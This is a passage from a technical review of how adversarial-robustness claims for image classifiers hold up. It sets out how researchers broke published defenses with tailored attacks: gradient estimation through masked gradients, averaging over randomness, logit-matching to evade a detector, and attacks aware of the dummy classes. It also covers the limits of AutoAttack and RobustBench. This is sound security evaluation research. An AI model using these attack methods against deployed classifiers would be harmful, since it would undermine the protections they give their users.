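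Even with a good loss function, an attack needs a suitable optimizer and enough steps. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to make different errors, and its original evaluation used only ten attack steps. At ε = 0.01, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and follows the decision boundary back toward the original, reduced accuracy to 0%.

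The last theme is defenses that include adversarial training. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. One version was also trained against an attack that did not average over the random deletions. Adding averaging to the attack reduced that version's accuracy to 32%, while the same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was probably too weak to make the network much more robust.

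### Thirteen out of thirteen

All thirteen defenses were weaker than their designers had claimed, but several kept some robustness. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for six of them. For ME-Net, the "before" figures come from Tramèr and colleagues, who reran the designers' attack.

| Defense | ε | Before | After the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
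| Error Correcting Codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

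The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. None of the attacks needed a new technique. One conference reviewer counted this as a weakness of the study, while Tramèr's team considered it the main finding. Designers already had the tools to test their defenses properly but used them incorrectly, often by reusing an attack that someone else had tailored to an earlier defense.

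The study's notes on individual cases record no adaptive attacks by the designers for four of the defenses, which leaves at most nine that were tested this way. Its general description, however, is that almost all of them were.

The result also doesn't estimate how many published defenses would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea. When they expected two to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report every defense they selected, so they didn't drop any that held up. But the sample contains few plain variants of adversarial training, the approach with the best record. The choice of defenses worried some reviewers at first, according to the review summary.

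### A defense built to destroy gradients

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to mask gradients on purpose. They changed only the activation function, the operation that a network applies to each layer's output before passing it on. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Theirs keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

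$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50). The function passes on (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture turns the layer's output into (3.00, 2.00, 2.01, 0.50), the function passes on (3.00, 0, 2.01, 0). The next layer receives the third unit's value instead of the second's, and applies different weights to it, so its output jumps. Under ReLU, the output would hardly have changed. The most robust networks kept 10% of the values in each layer. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, almost any small change to an input changes which units' values are passed on.

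They argued that BPDA would fail here because the errors of its smooth approximations would build up from layer to layer. In their tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network kept 50.7% accuracy with the new activation function and 43.6% with ReLU. White-box attacks did more damage than adversarial examples transferred from another network, which normally counts as evidence against gradient masking.

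Tramèr and colleagues gave this evidence little weight because transfer attacks are often weak. Even networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally. A white-box attack can outperform a weak transfer attack and still fail badly. The designers had not tried an attack that queries the defended network directly.

Tramèr's team first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used 20 to 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted how the network's scores changed as they moved a picture slightly in a random direction. The plot had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient measures only the slope within one flat stretch, not the jumps, where most of the change happens.

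A staircase has the same property. Each tread is level, so someone who measures the slope under their feet gets zero everywhere. To find out which way the stairs go up, they have to compare heights several steps apart. The attack did this with random noise about as large as the perturbation bound, which spans many of the flat stretches. A standard estimate of this kind is

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \left[ L(x+\delta_i) - L(x-\delta_i) \right]$$

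where L is the loss, each δᵢ is a random change to the picture, and σ is the typical size of the noise, here 8/255. If adding δᵢ raises the loss and subtracting it lowers the loss, δᵢ pulls the estimate in its own direction. Over many draws, the accidental jumps tend to cancel and the overall slope remains. PGD can then follow g in place of the gradient.

With 100 steps and 20,000 noisy copies per step, the attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and from 13.1% to 0% on a normally trained one. The new activation function had therefore made adversarial training worse, since the designers measured about 44% accuracy under attack for adversarial training without it.

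The published descriptions of the attack differ on how it estimates the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' conference paper describes it as using finite differences, which compare losses as above, but the formula in the longer version averages the gradients at the noisy points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, classifies the method as a white-box attack with a special averaging technique. The difference matters to anyone repeating the attack, because gradients measured between the jumps in the loss don't capture the size of those jumps, even when averaged.

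### A detector, where the objective is the hard part

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a way to detect and reject adversarial examples, based on the idea that noise changes the network's scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image. An attacker therefore has to both make the network misclassify the image and get past the detector.

Let y be the class that the network predicts for a picture x, and let i be some other class. The detector compares the gap between their logits with and without random noise δ. Tramèr and colleagues rearranged its test statistic into two parts:

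$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

The first part, s₁, is class i's average lead over the predicted class after noise is added, so it is negative when the prediction is stable. The second part, s₂, is the predicted class's lead over class i on the picture as submitted. The detector rejects the picture if s₁ + s₂ exceeds a threshold for any class i other than the predicted one.

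The rearrangement explains why ready-made attacks fail. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern, with a threshold of 3.

| Input | s₂, lead as submitted | s₁, other class's lead under noise | Sum | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5 | −4 | 1 | No |
| PGD | 20 | −8 | 12 | Yes |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise (EOT) | 25 | −18 | 7 | Yes |

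PGD tries to maximize the loss, which makes the network far too confident in the wrong answer. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the answer. Roth's team had tested PGD with EOT, the usual way to handle randomness. EOT makes the wrong answer more stable under noise but doesn't reduce the excessive confidence, and the attack still rarely succeeded.

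An attacker therefore needs a wrong answer with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying. They picked an unaltered picture xₜ from another class, recorded its logits, and used PGD to find a small change that gave the attacked picture x′ the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \left\| z(x') - z(x_t) \right\|_2^2$$

The attack still uses PGD with a bound of 8/255 and changes only the objective. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at this bound. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the adversarial images. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr's team also averaged the matching objective over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary pictures. EOT had helped the designers little because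 they had applied it to the wrong objective.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. Tramèr's team expected the attack to work poorly if someone combined the detector with an adversarially trained network, because such networks make it hard to copy another picture's logits with a small change. They left that case open.

### Would AutoAttack have been enough?

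Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people have to design them by hand for each defense. Two conference reviewers cited AutoAttack as a counterexample. One asked why query-based attacks, which need only the network's outputs, could not defeat all thirteen defenses. The other pointed out that better-tuned PGD, which AutoAttack automates, had broken several of the defenses, and asked how many needed a tailored attack.

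The team replied that AutoAttack's results supported their claim. AutoAttack had left the k-winners-take-all defense with 19% accuracy, while the team had reduced it to 0%. Five of the thirteen defenses detect adversarial inputs, and AutoAttack has no objective for evading a detector. It also does not directly apply to one of those five, a speech recognition defense, or to a defense against changes to a small number of pixels. Query-based attacks routinely fail against defenses that use randomness.

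They also argued that someone could defeat the suite by starting with a defense on which FAB and Square Attack already fail and adding a component that rounds values, which masks the gradients from PGD. AutoAttack would then find no adversarial examples, but a person who noticed the rounding could easily work around it. They did not test this recipe in an experiment, but the thermometer encoding case had already shown how much a rounding step can weaken an ordinary gradient attack.

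Both teams had tested four of the same defenses, and their results on these are closer than the reply suggests. The table uses Croce and Hein's published figures for AutoAttack.

| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 26.3% | 32% |
| Network of Pang and colleagues | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
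| Ensemble Diversity | 0.00% (ε = 0.02) | 0% (ε = 0.01) |

AutoAttack showed that the reported robustness of all four defenses was far too high. It lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from the reported 52.4% by enough to show that the defense was worse than ordinary adversarial training. On the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, it did better than the tailored attack. For k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack was run on a DenseNet-121 and the tailored attack on a ResNet-18, so the 18-point gap between their results may partly reflect the difference in architecture.

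Some of that gap also comes from extra computation. A full run of the tailored attack evaluates the network two million times per image, about 200 times AutoAttack's budget. Square Attack alone had reached 8.0% with more queries and restarts.

In their reply, Tramèr's team called AutoAttack a strong non-adaptive baseline. They also agreed that defenses based on adversarial training usually need no tailored attack, because such training does not change the procedure the network uses to classify a picture. The four shared cases suggest that, for ordinary image classifiers, tailoring affects how far accuracy falls more than whether a tester notices a problem. Tailoring helps more against detectors, because AutoAttack cannot attack the complete defense.

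The claim that nobody can automate tailoring goes further than these results show. Tramèr and colleagues supported it with an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust. This is a good argument against relying on any attack fixed in advance, but a weaker one against relying on a program that studies each new defense and writes a new attack for it. Researchers have since tested this idea with AI agents.

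### What tailoring costs

Tailoring an attack mainly takes expert time. Tramèr and colleagues give no figure in hours, but for each defense they had to read the paper and the code, reproduce results and work through failed attempts. Computation can also limit the search. On Mixup Inference, they stopped at 43.9% accuracy because the blending made each run computationally intensive, although they thought further repetitions would probably lower it. One version of ME-Net took about a second to process a picture, so they tried no new ideas on it and reused their best attack from the faster version.

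The result also depends on who builds the attack. One detector for speech recognition systems compares the transcript of the first half of a recording with the first half of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three tailored attacks, one of them almost the same as the attack Tramèr's team had in mind. That attack often failed even with no limit on the size of the change, when any working attack should eventually succeed. Tramèr's team wrote their own version and took care over details, such as making the transcript of the first half match the start of the phrase they wanted rather than the start of the current transcript. Their version succeeded every time, and the changes it needed were only slightly larger than on an undefended system, with a median of 46 against 41 on a scale of 65,536 values.

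Even experts make mistakes when tailoring attacks. Tramèr's team broke the generative classifier with a complicated attack and only then noticed a simpler one that worked every time. They also wrongly expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to withstand their attacks.

That defense still had 11% accuracy in one version and 37% in the other when Tramèr's team stopped attacking it. A tailored attack has no fixed limit on effort, so its designers have to decide when to stop. The team judged that they could gain little more, because the defense was simple, showed no sign of masking, and lost only one more point of accuracy when they doubled the number of steps and used ten random starts. They left it as an exercise for readers to find out whether the accuracy could go lower.

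## Which defenses passed a standard suite and fell to a tailored attack?

AutoAttack had already exposed most of the overstated robustness of the four defenses that both teams tested in 2020. Newer cases are more revealing because the defenses kept high scores under AutoAttack and researchers then broke them with tailored attacks. All the cases here are image classifiers, and the results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 unless noted.

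### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that combines many predictions about the same picture. It shrinks the picture to several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, enlarges the copies to full size and adds noise again. It also randomly varies properties such as contrast and color. The network processes all the copies together, and a small classifier attached to each of several layers scores every class.

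The defense then combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. If Z is the score that layer l gives to class c, the rule first computes

$$A_{l,c} = Z_{l,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{l,c'} \qquad\qquad B_{l,c} = A_{l,c} - \max_{l'} A_{l',c}$$

and then takes the third-highest value of B across the layers as the final score of class c. The subtractions and the choice of third place keep any one overconfident layer from deciding the answer.

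Researchers had good reasons to take the defense seriously. It was over 90% accurate on clean images, needed no adversarial training, and scored high but not implausibly high under AutoAttack. Its gradients also looked meaningful. Following the gradient from a blank image toward "cat" produced catlike features. Researchers had seen this before in robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were not masked.

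Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its designers' code and attacked it in stages. The table gives the defense's accuracy after each stage, including results on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
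| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The 500-step PGD attack used no knowledge of the defense, yet it beat AutoAttack by almost eight points. Zhang and colleagues think the number of steps explains the gap. The defense draws new noise at every step, so a long run averages out some of the randomness.

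The next stage removed CrossMax, which obstructs an attacker by limiting which layers affect the gradient. Suppose five layers have values of 0, −0.4, −1.1, −2.0 and −3.5 for "cat" after the two subtractions. CrossMax returns the third-highest value, −1.1. Its gradient depends only on the third-placed layer and, through the second subtraction, on the first-placed one. The other three layers contribute nothing until a change in the picture alters the ranking, and then the gradient abruptly switches to different layers. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average so that every layer contributed to the gradient.

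Accuracy fell on the altered copy, either because CrossMax had been making the network robust or because it had only been hiding the network's weaknesses. The adversarial examples from the copy also lowered the real defense's accuracy, from 54.0% to 32.6%, which showed that CrossMax had been masking the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues then used EOT to deal with the random noise. When they plotted the loss around a picture, it was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they held the noise fixed. EOT averaged over many draws of the noise to recover the broad slope, which lowered accuracy by another five points. The last stage used up to 100 draws per gradient and the older loss by Carlini and Wagner. It lowered accuracy by 16 points, almost as much as removing CrossMax, without any new insight into the defense.

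The second attack came from a team that had been working on the defense independently. They ran Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, on the copy without CrossMax and averaged over 100 draws. This cut robust accuracy to 16.4%, and more steps and a wider initial search lowered it to 13.8%.

All these figures come from 100 test pictures. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten runs to allow for the defense's randomness, but sampling error is still about 6 points either way for the lowest figure and 10 points for AutoAttack's. The gap of 51 points is far larger than that. The difference between 11.3% and 10.9% means little. These results replace those in the first version of the study, which had a bug that allowed changes larger than ε. They apply only to the released code. The designers had claimed 72% for the defense alone and more with adversarial training, but they did not release the larger,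 longer-trained models behind their higher figures.

A unit test had also indicated that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. The gradients looked meaningful, but this turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, as it had been for ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

### A front end that hides the gradient

Tramèr's team had argued that someone could defeat AutoAttack by adding gradient masking to a defense that already resists Square Attack, but had not tested the idea. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a defense that works much this way.

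One defense puts a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Only this front end is trained, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end contains no rounding or other abrupt step, and it has a shortcut that carries the input directly to the output, which normally helps gradients flow. Even so, it masked the gradient almost completely on every model tested.

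They then combined three such models and picked one at random for each prediction. The table shows the effect of each component on ResNet-18, a common image network, with no adversarial training of the classifier itself. The last column shows results under a BPDA attack, which ignores the front end when computing gradients.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 0% | 1% | not run |
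| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three plain networks, chosen at random | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Three networks with front ends, chosen at random | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Choosing the network at random stops Square Attack but not PGD. When the network can change between queries, a change in the score may come from the switch of network rather than from Square Attack's latest change to the input. Neither attack works well against a model that combines the front end with the random choice, although the model has almost no real robustness.

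The gap was largest when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained for small changes, up to 2/255. A random ensemble of three, each with a front end, was 94.4% accurate on clean pictures and 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time. A tailored attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. These results are from 500 pictures, with 99% margins of 2.5 and 3.6 points.

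For the tailored attack, Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the classifier without its front end, then submitted the resulting images to the full ensemble. The front end barely changes a picture, so an adversarial example for the classifier alone will usually fool the whole system.

AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses contains only Auto-PGD with EOT. The package suggests this version when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. They added Square Attack to this version, and without Square Attack the ensemble would have scored 92.4%.

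Randomness alone doesn't explain the result. In a control experiment, Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three kinds of adversarially trained network without front ends. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual members under PGD. The random choice therefore didn't prevent AutoAttack from working when the gradients were usable.

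### Dummy classes and the wrong success condition

The next defense led the suite to attack the wrong target. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, doubled the number of a classifier's outputs, giving each real class a matching "dummy" class. During training, the label for an unaltered picture puts 75% of its weight on the real class and 25% on the dummy, while the label for an adversarial example puts all its weight on the dummy. When the defense is in use, a final step converts any dummy answer back to the matching real class, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

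Adding the method to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. This was striking because adversarial training usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

AutoAttack considers a picture broken when some other output exceeds the true class y:

$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i < 0$$

For this defense, the attacker has to push a different class above both the true class and its partner:

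$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog", 4 for "dummy cat" and 0 for "dummy dog". The first condition holds, since 2 − 4 is negative. The second does not, since 4 − 1 is positive, and the defense correctly outputs "cat". Training has made "dummy cat" the easiest wrong output to reach, so an attack on the raw outputs tends to end there. The suite then marks the picture as broken and stops attacking it. The defense's final step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the picture counts toward robust accuracy.

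Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack around the second condition. Its loss lowers the scores of the true class and its partner together:

$$L = \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and z̃ is the logits divided by the gap between the two highest logits, which avoids the rounding problems that large logits cause. The weight α moves toward 1 when the true class scores higher than its partner and toward 0 when it scores lower, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two is higher. The constant c sets how sharply α switches.

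With 100 iterations, the attack left 32.01% accuracy, and a longer version that also aimed at specific wrong classes left 29.52%. It overtook AutoAttack's final result at the third iteration. One chart gives 35.60% and 26.42% for the two versions, so the figures are uncertain by a few points. Yu and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six cases, the new attack left less accuracy than AutoAttack had left on networks trained the same way without dummy classes, so the dummy classes had apparently made these networks less robust.

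Yu and colleagues blame AutoAttack's objective, but the suite was also working on the wrong output. A tester could have merged each pair of scores before running it:

$$m_i = \max(z_i,\, z_{i+K})$$

AutoAttack's ordinary condition, applied to the merged scores m, is the same as the second condition above. Running AutoAttack on m takes about one changed line of code and no new attack. Yu and colleagues do not report this test. They state that attacking the combined output would be insufficient, and their nearest evidence is an experiment that made α switch abruptly between 0 and 1. That version was weaker than the smooth one, so AutoAttack on merged scores might have left more than 29.5%. We don't know how much of the 29-point gap it would have closed.

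The choice of output follows from the threat model. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but not the conversion step, because it runs outside the network and designers could shuffle the pairing. They acknowledge that an attacker could work out the pairs by querying the system. With ten classes, the pairing is a very small secret, and under Kerckhoffs' principle a tester would assume that the attacker knows it.

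They also considered whether an attacker could avoid the dummy partners by aiming at other classes. Their ten-step PGD attack, aimed at a randomly chosen class, left accuracy at about 70%, compared with 65.10% for the untargeted version. They found this reassuring, but an attack with one random target and ten steps is weak, and the longer version of Yu's attack shows that better targeting helps.

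### Defenses that do extra work on each input

Some defenses run an optimization on every picture they receive, to clean the picture or to adjust the network to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine of them and found that all nine papers had overstated robustness. Four of the defenses made an already robust network weaker, and one took 518 times as long as the plain network to classify a picture. The original evaluations used various attacks, and at least two used AutoAttack in a misleading way, so the nine cases are not all failures of AutoAttack.

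SODEF, one of these defenses, adds a layer that solves a differential equation. Its designers reported 57.76% accuracy, compared with 53.69% for the adversarially trained network underneath. They ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly, then ran it on the underlying network and passed the resulting pictures to SODEF. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. The underlying network withstood the attack on more than half the pictures, so most of the pictures SODEF received in the second test were unaltered.

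Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with Auto-PGD, keeping the altered pictures even when they had not fooled the underlying network. SODEF's accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 60.9% using AutoAttack's output. An altered picture that narrowly fails to fool one network may still fool a slightly different one.

The direct test had a separate fault, which was that it gave AutoAttack inaccurate gradients. SODEF's designers computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation numerically instead of storing every intermediate result. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient directly and ran AutoAttack again. Accuracy fell to 49.28%, lower than without the defense, so the suite could break SODEF when its gradients were accurate.

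The other case was a defense by Mao and colleagues that tries to reverse an attack before classifying the picture. They too had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and transferred the resulting pictures to the defense, measuring 67.79% accuracy. An older attack reduced accuracy to 63.83%, even though AutoAttack should be stronger. Croce and colleagues traced this discrepancy to the same default setting. When they attacked the complete defense with Auto-PGD, BPDA and EOT, accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the underlying network's. They had to process pictures in smaller batches than Mao and colleagues did, which may have weakened the defense slightly, although transferred attacks gave nearly the same results as in the original paper.

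A third defense among the nine interferes even with an attack that doesn't use gradients. It adjusts each picture to make the network more confident in whatever answer it already gives. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it pushes the scores so close to their limits that neither PGD nor Square Attack can easily detect whether a change has helped. Its reported accuracy under attack was 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defense.

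### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are generative networks trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to drown out an attacker's small change, uses the model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure is the best known, and its designers reported 71.29% accuracy.

Lee and Kim identified two separate reasons why such figures were too high. The first was again the adjoint method. Computing the exact gradient requires tracing the calculation back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under the same attack (PGD averaged over 20 random draws), DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs.

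Lee and Kim then used this better way of computing gradients to compare attacks on 512 images over five runs. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. For ADP, a similar, earlier purifier, accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with EOT. They recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for this family of defenses. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, reports a further attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, in a setting where Lee and Kim's approach had reduced it to 51.13%.

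BPDA had also made defenses look more robust than they were. Designers often used it with the simplest stand-in for the purifier, a function that returns its input unchanged. This left GDMP, another diffusion purifier, with 75.59% accuracy, while Lee and Kim's gradients left it with 24.06%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains the difference. It finds that blurring and JPEG compression change clean pictures little, while diffusion changes them substantially. The same stand-in had worked on Boytsov and colleagues' front end because that network left its input almost unchanged.

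Researchers disagree about how much AutoAttack is to blame for its failure against diffusion purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute gradients, and the large amount of randomness in purification. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in every earlier program for computing the exact gradients. In some programs, for example, a rounding difference made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification. Earlier testers had also averaged too few random draws because AutoAttack's code processes them one at a time. After correcting these problems and using up to 128 draws, Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack did much better than the earlier attacks, including some designed for diffusion purifiers.

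The way testers counted successes also mattered. Most earlier studies purified each finished adversarial example once and recorded the answer. Suppose the defense classifies an altered picture correctly 90% of the time. A single trial will probably show it as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that DiffPure misclassified 46.3% of pictures on some draws but not on others. Kassis and colleagues used corrected gradients, counted any failure in repeated trials, and measured robust accuracy below 17.19%. That figure can't be compared directly with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because it assumes the attacker can try again.

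The two teams also disagree about EOT. Wang, Fu and their coauthors argue that different random draws can have different weaknesses, so averaging their gradients may cancel the useful directions. Their attack therefore gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues report that this weighting weakens the attack once the gradients are correct.

They also tried to repair the defense by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote, which restored some robustness to changes within the usual bounds. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote with smooth changes spread over many pixels. They distinguish these changes from attacks within the usual bounds, so this result does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255.

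Designers still test purifiers with the suite despite these findings. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and that PGD with EOT is more effective. It still reports results under AutoAttack with full gradients so that readers can compare them with those of adversarial training.

### Three causes, and a biased sample

The table lists the cases in which both results are available. The last column gives the main reason for the gap.

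| Defense | Accuracy in the standard test | Accuracy under the better attack | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | Masked gradients and randomness |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 90.8% | 18.2% | Masked gradients and randomness |
| Dummy classes | 58.61% | 29.52% | Mismatched objective |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 49.28% | Inaccurate gradients |
| Defense by Mao and colleagues | 67.0% (transferred) | 58.4% | Unaltered pictures in the transfer |
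| DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% | Randomness and difficult gradients |
| ADP | 59.53% | 33.48% | Randomness and difficult gradients |

Masked or inaccurate gradients mislead three of AutoAttack's four components, leaving Square Attack as the main safeguard. Randomness weakens Square Attack and also makes each gradient less reliable. That is why the two largest gaps, of 51 and 73 points, occurred in defenses that combined randomness with masked or inaccurate gradients. A mismatched objective is a different problem, because the search can work perfectly and still produce images that don't fool the defense. The transfer error is similar, because there too the suite attacked something other than the complete defense.

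In most of these cases, as in the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, the successful attack used familiar search methods. Much of the success against the first two defenses came from Auto-PGD, once researchers had removed CrossMax or bypassed the front end, and AutoAttack broke SODEF when it had accurate gradients. Researchers tailored the attacks mostly by choosing which function to attack and how to compute its gradient.

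These cases cannot show how often a good AutoAttack score is wrong, because researchers tend to re-attack defenses they already suspect. Zhang and colleagues noted that ensemble everything everywhere mostly combined ideas that had failed before. Croce and colleagues chose a family of defenses whose design was known to interfere with standard attacks, and Yu and colleagues started from a specific flaw in how the dummy classes had been tested. Boytsov and colleagues built their example themselves, so it proves that a very large gap is possible but is not evidence of how common such gaps are.

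Publication probably adds to the bias, since a broken defense makes a more interesting paper than a failed attempt to break one. But many published defenses have never faced a serious attack, and some of those may be weak too. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw defenses at random from those with good AutoAttack scores, spend similar effort attacking each one, and publish every result.

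## When can the result of a standard suite be trusted?

AutoAttack's large failures have mostly been on unusual designs that researchers were already suspicious of. It has done much better on deterministic image classifiers that get their robustness from adversarial training, the kind of network it suits best. Most of the evidence comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness.

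### What RobustBench accepts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the leaderboard around AutoAttack and limited it to classifiers on which they expected the suite to work. A classifier has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. If a network rounds its inputs, for example, gradient attacks cannot work, and attacks without gradients tend to be weaker. BPDA can get around the rounding, but someone has to choose the smooth stand-in for each defense, which is hard to standardize.
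- It contains no randomness. Random draws make gradient estimates noisy. They also change the meaning of robust accuracy, because the answer to the same picture can vary.
- It does not run an optimization on each input. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The second condition excludes Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the random ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues, and the diffusion purifiers. The third excludes the defense by Mao and colleagues. But the defense with dummy classes seems to meet all three conditions, and SODEF is on the leaderboard, so the conditions reduce the risk of a misleading score without removing it. Croce and colleagues concede that the conditions may also bias the leaderboard, but they preferred to leave out some defenses so that the test would be reliable for the rest.

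To get a network listed on the RobustBench leaderboard, its designers must publish a paper and share the trained network, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself. Anyone can then submit the result of a stronger attack. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy reported so far in a "best known" column next to AutoAttack's figure and ranks networks by that column.

### How the scores have held up

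In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For 83 of them, the best known robust accuracy was the same as the accuracy under AutoAttack, and for another eleven it was at most 0.13 percentage points lower. The top-ranked network had 73.71% on both measures.

The other five had larger gaps. The k-winners-take-all network had the largest, falling from 18.50% to 7.40%. SODEF was next, with a gap of 7.08 points, followed by two networks that use MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's internal features. The fifth, a mixture of two networks, had a gap of 0.37 points, which its own designers found.

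SODEF and MeanSparse are each added to a network that someone else had already trained adversarially. The table compares each network with and without the addition, and includes a MeanSparse entry from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

| Addition and underlying network | Best known, without the addition | AutoAttack, with it | Best known, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
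| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
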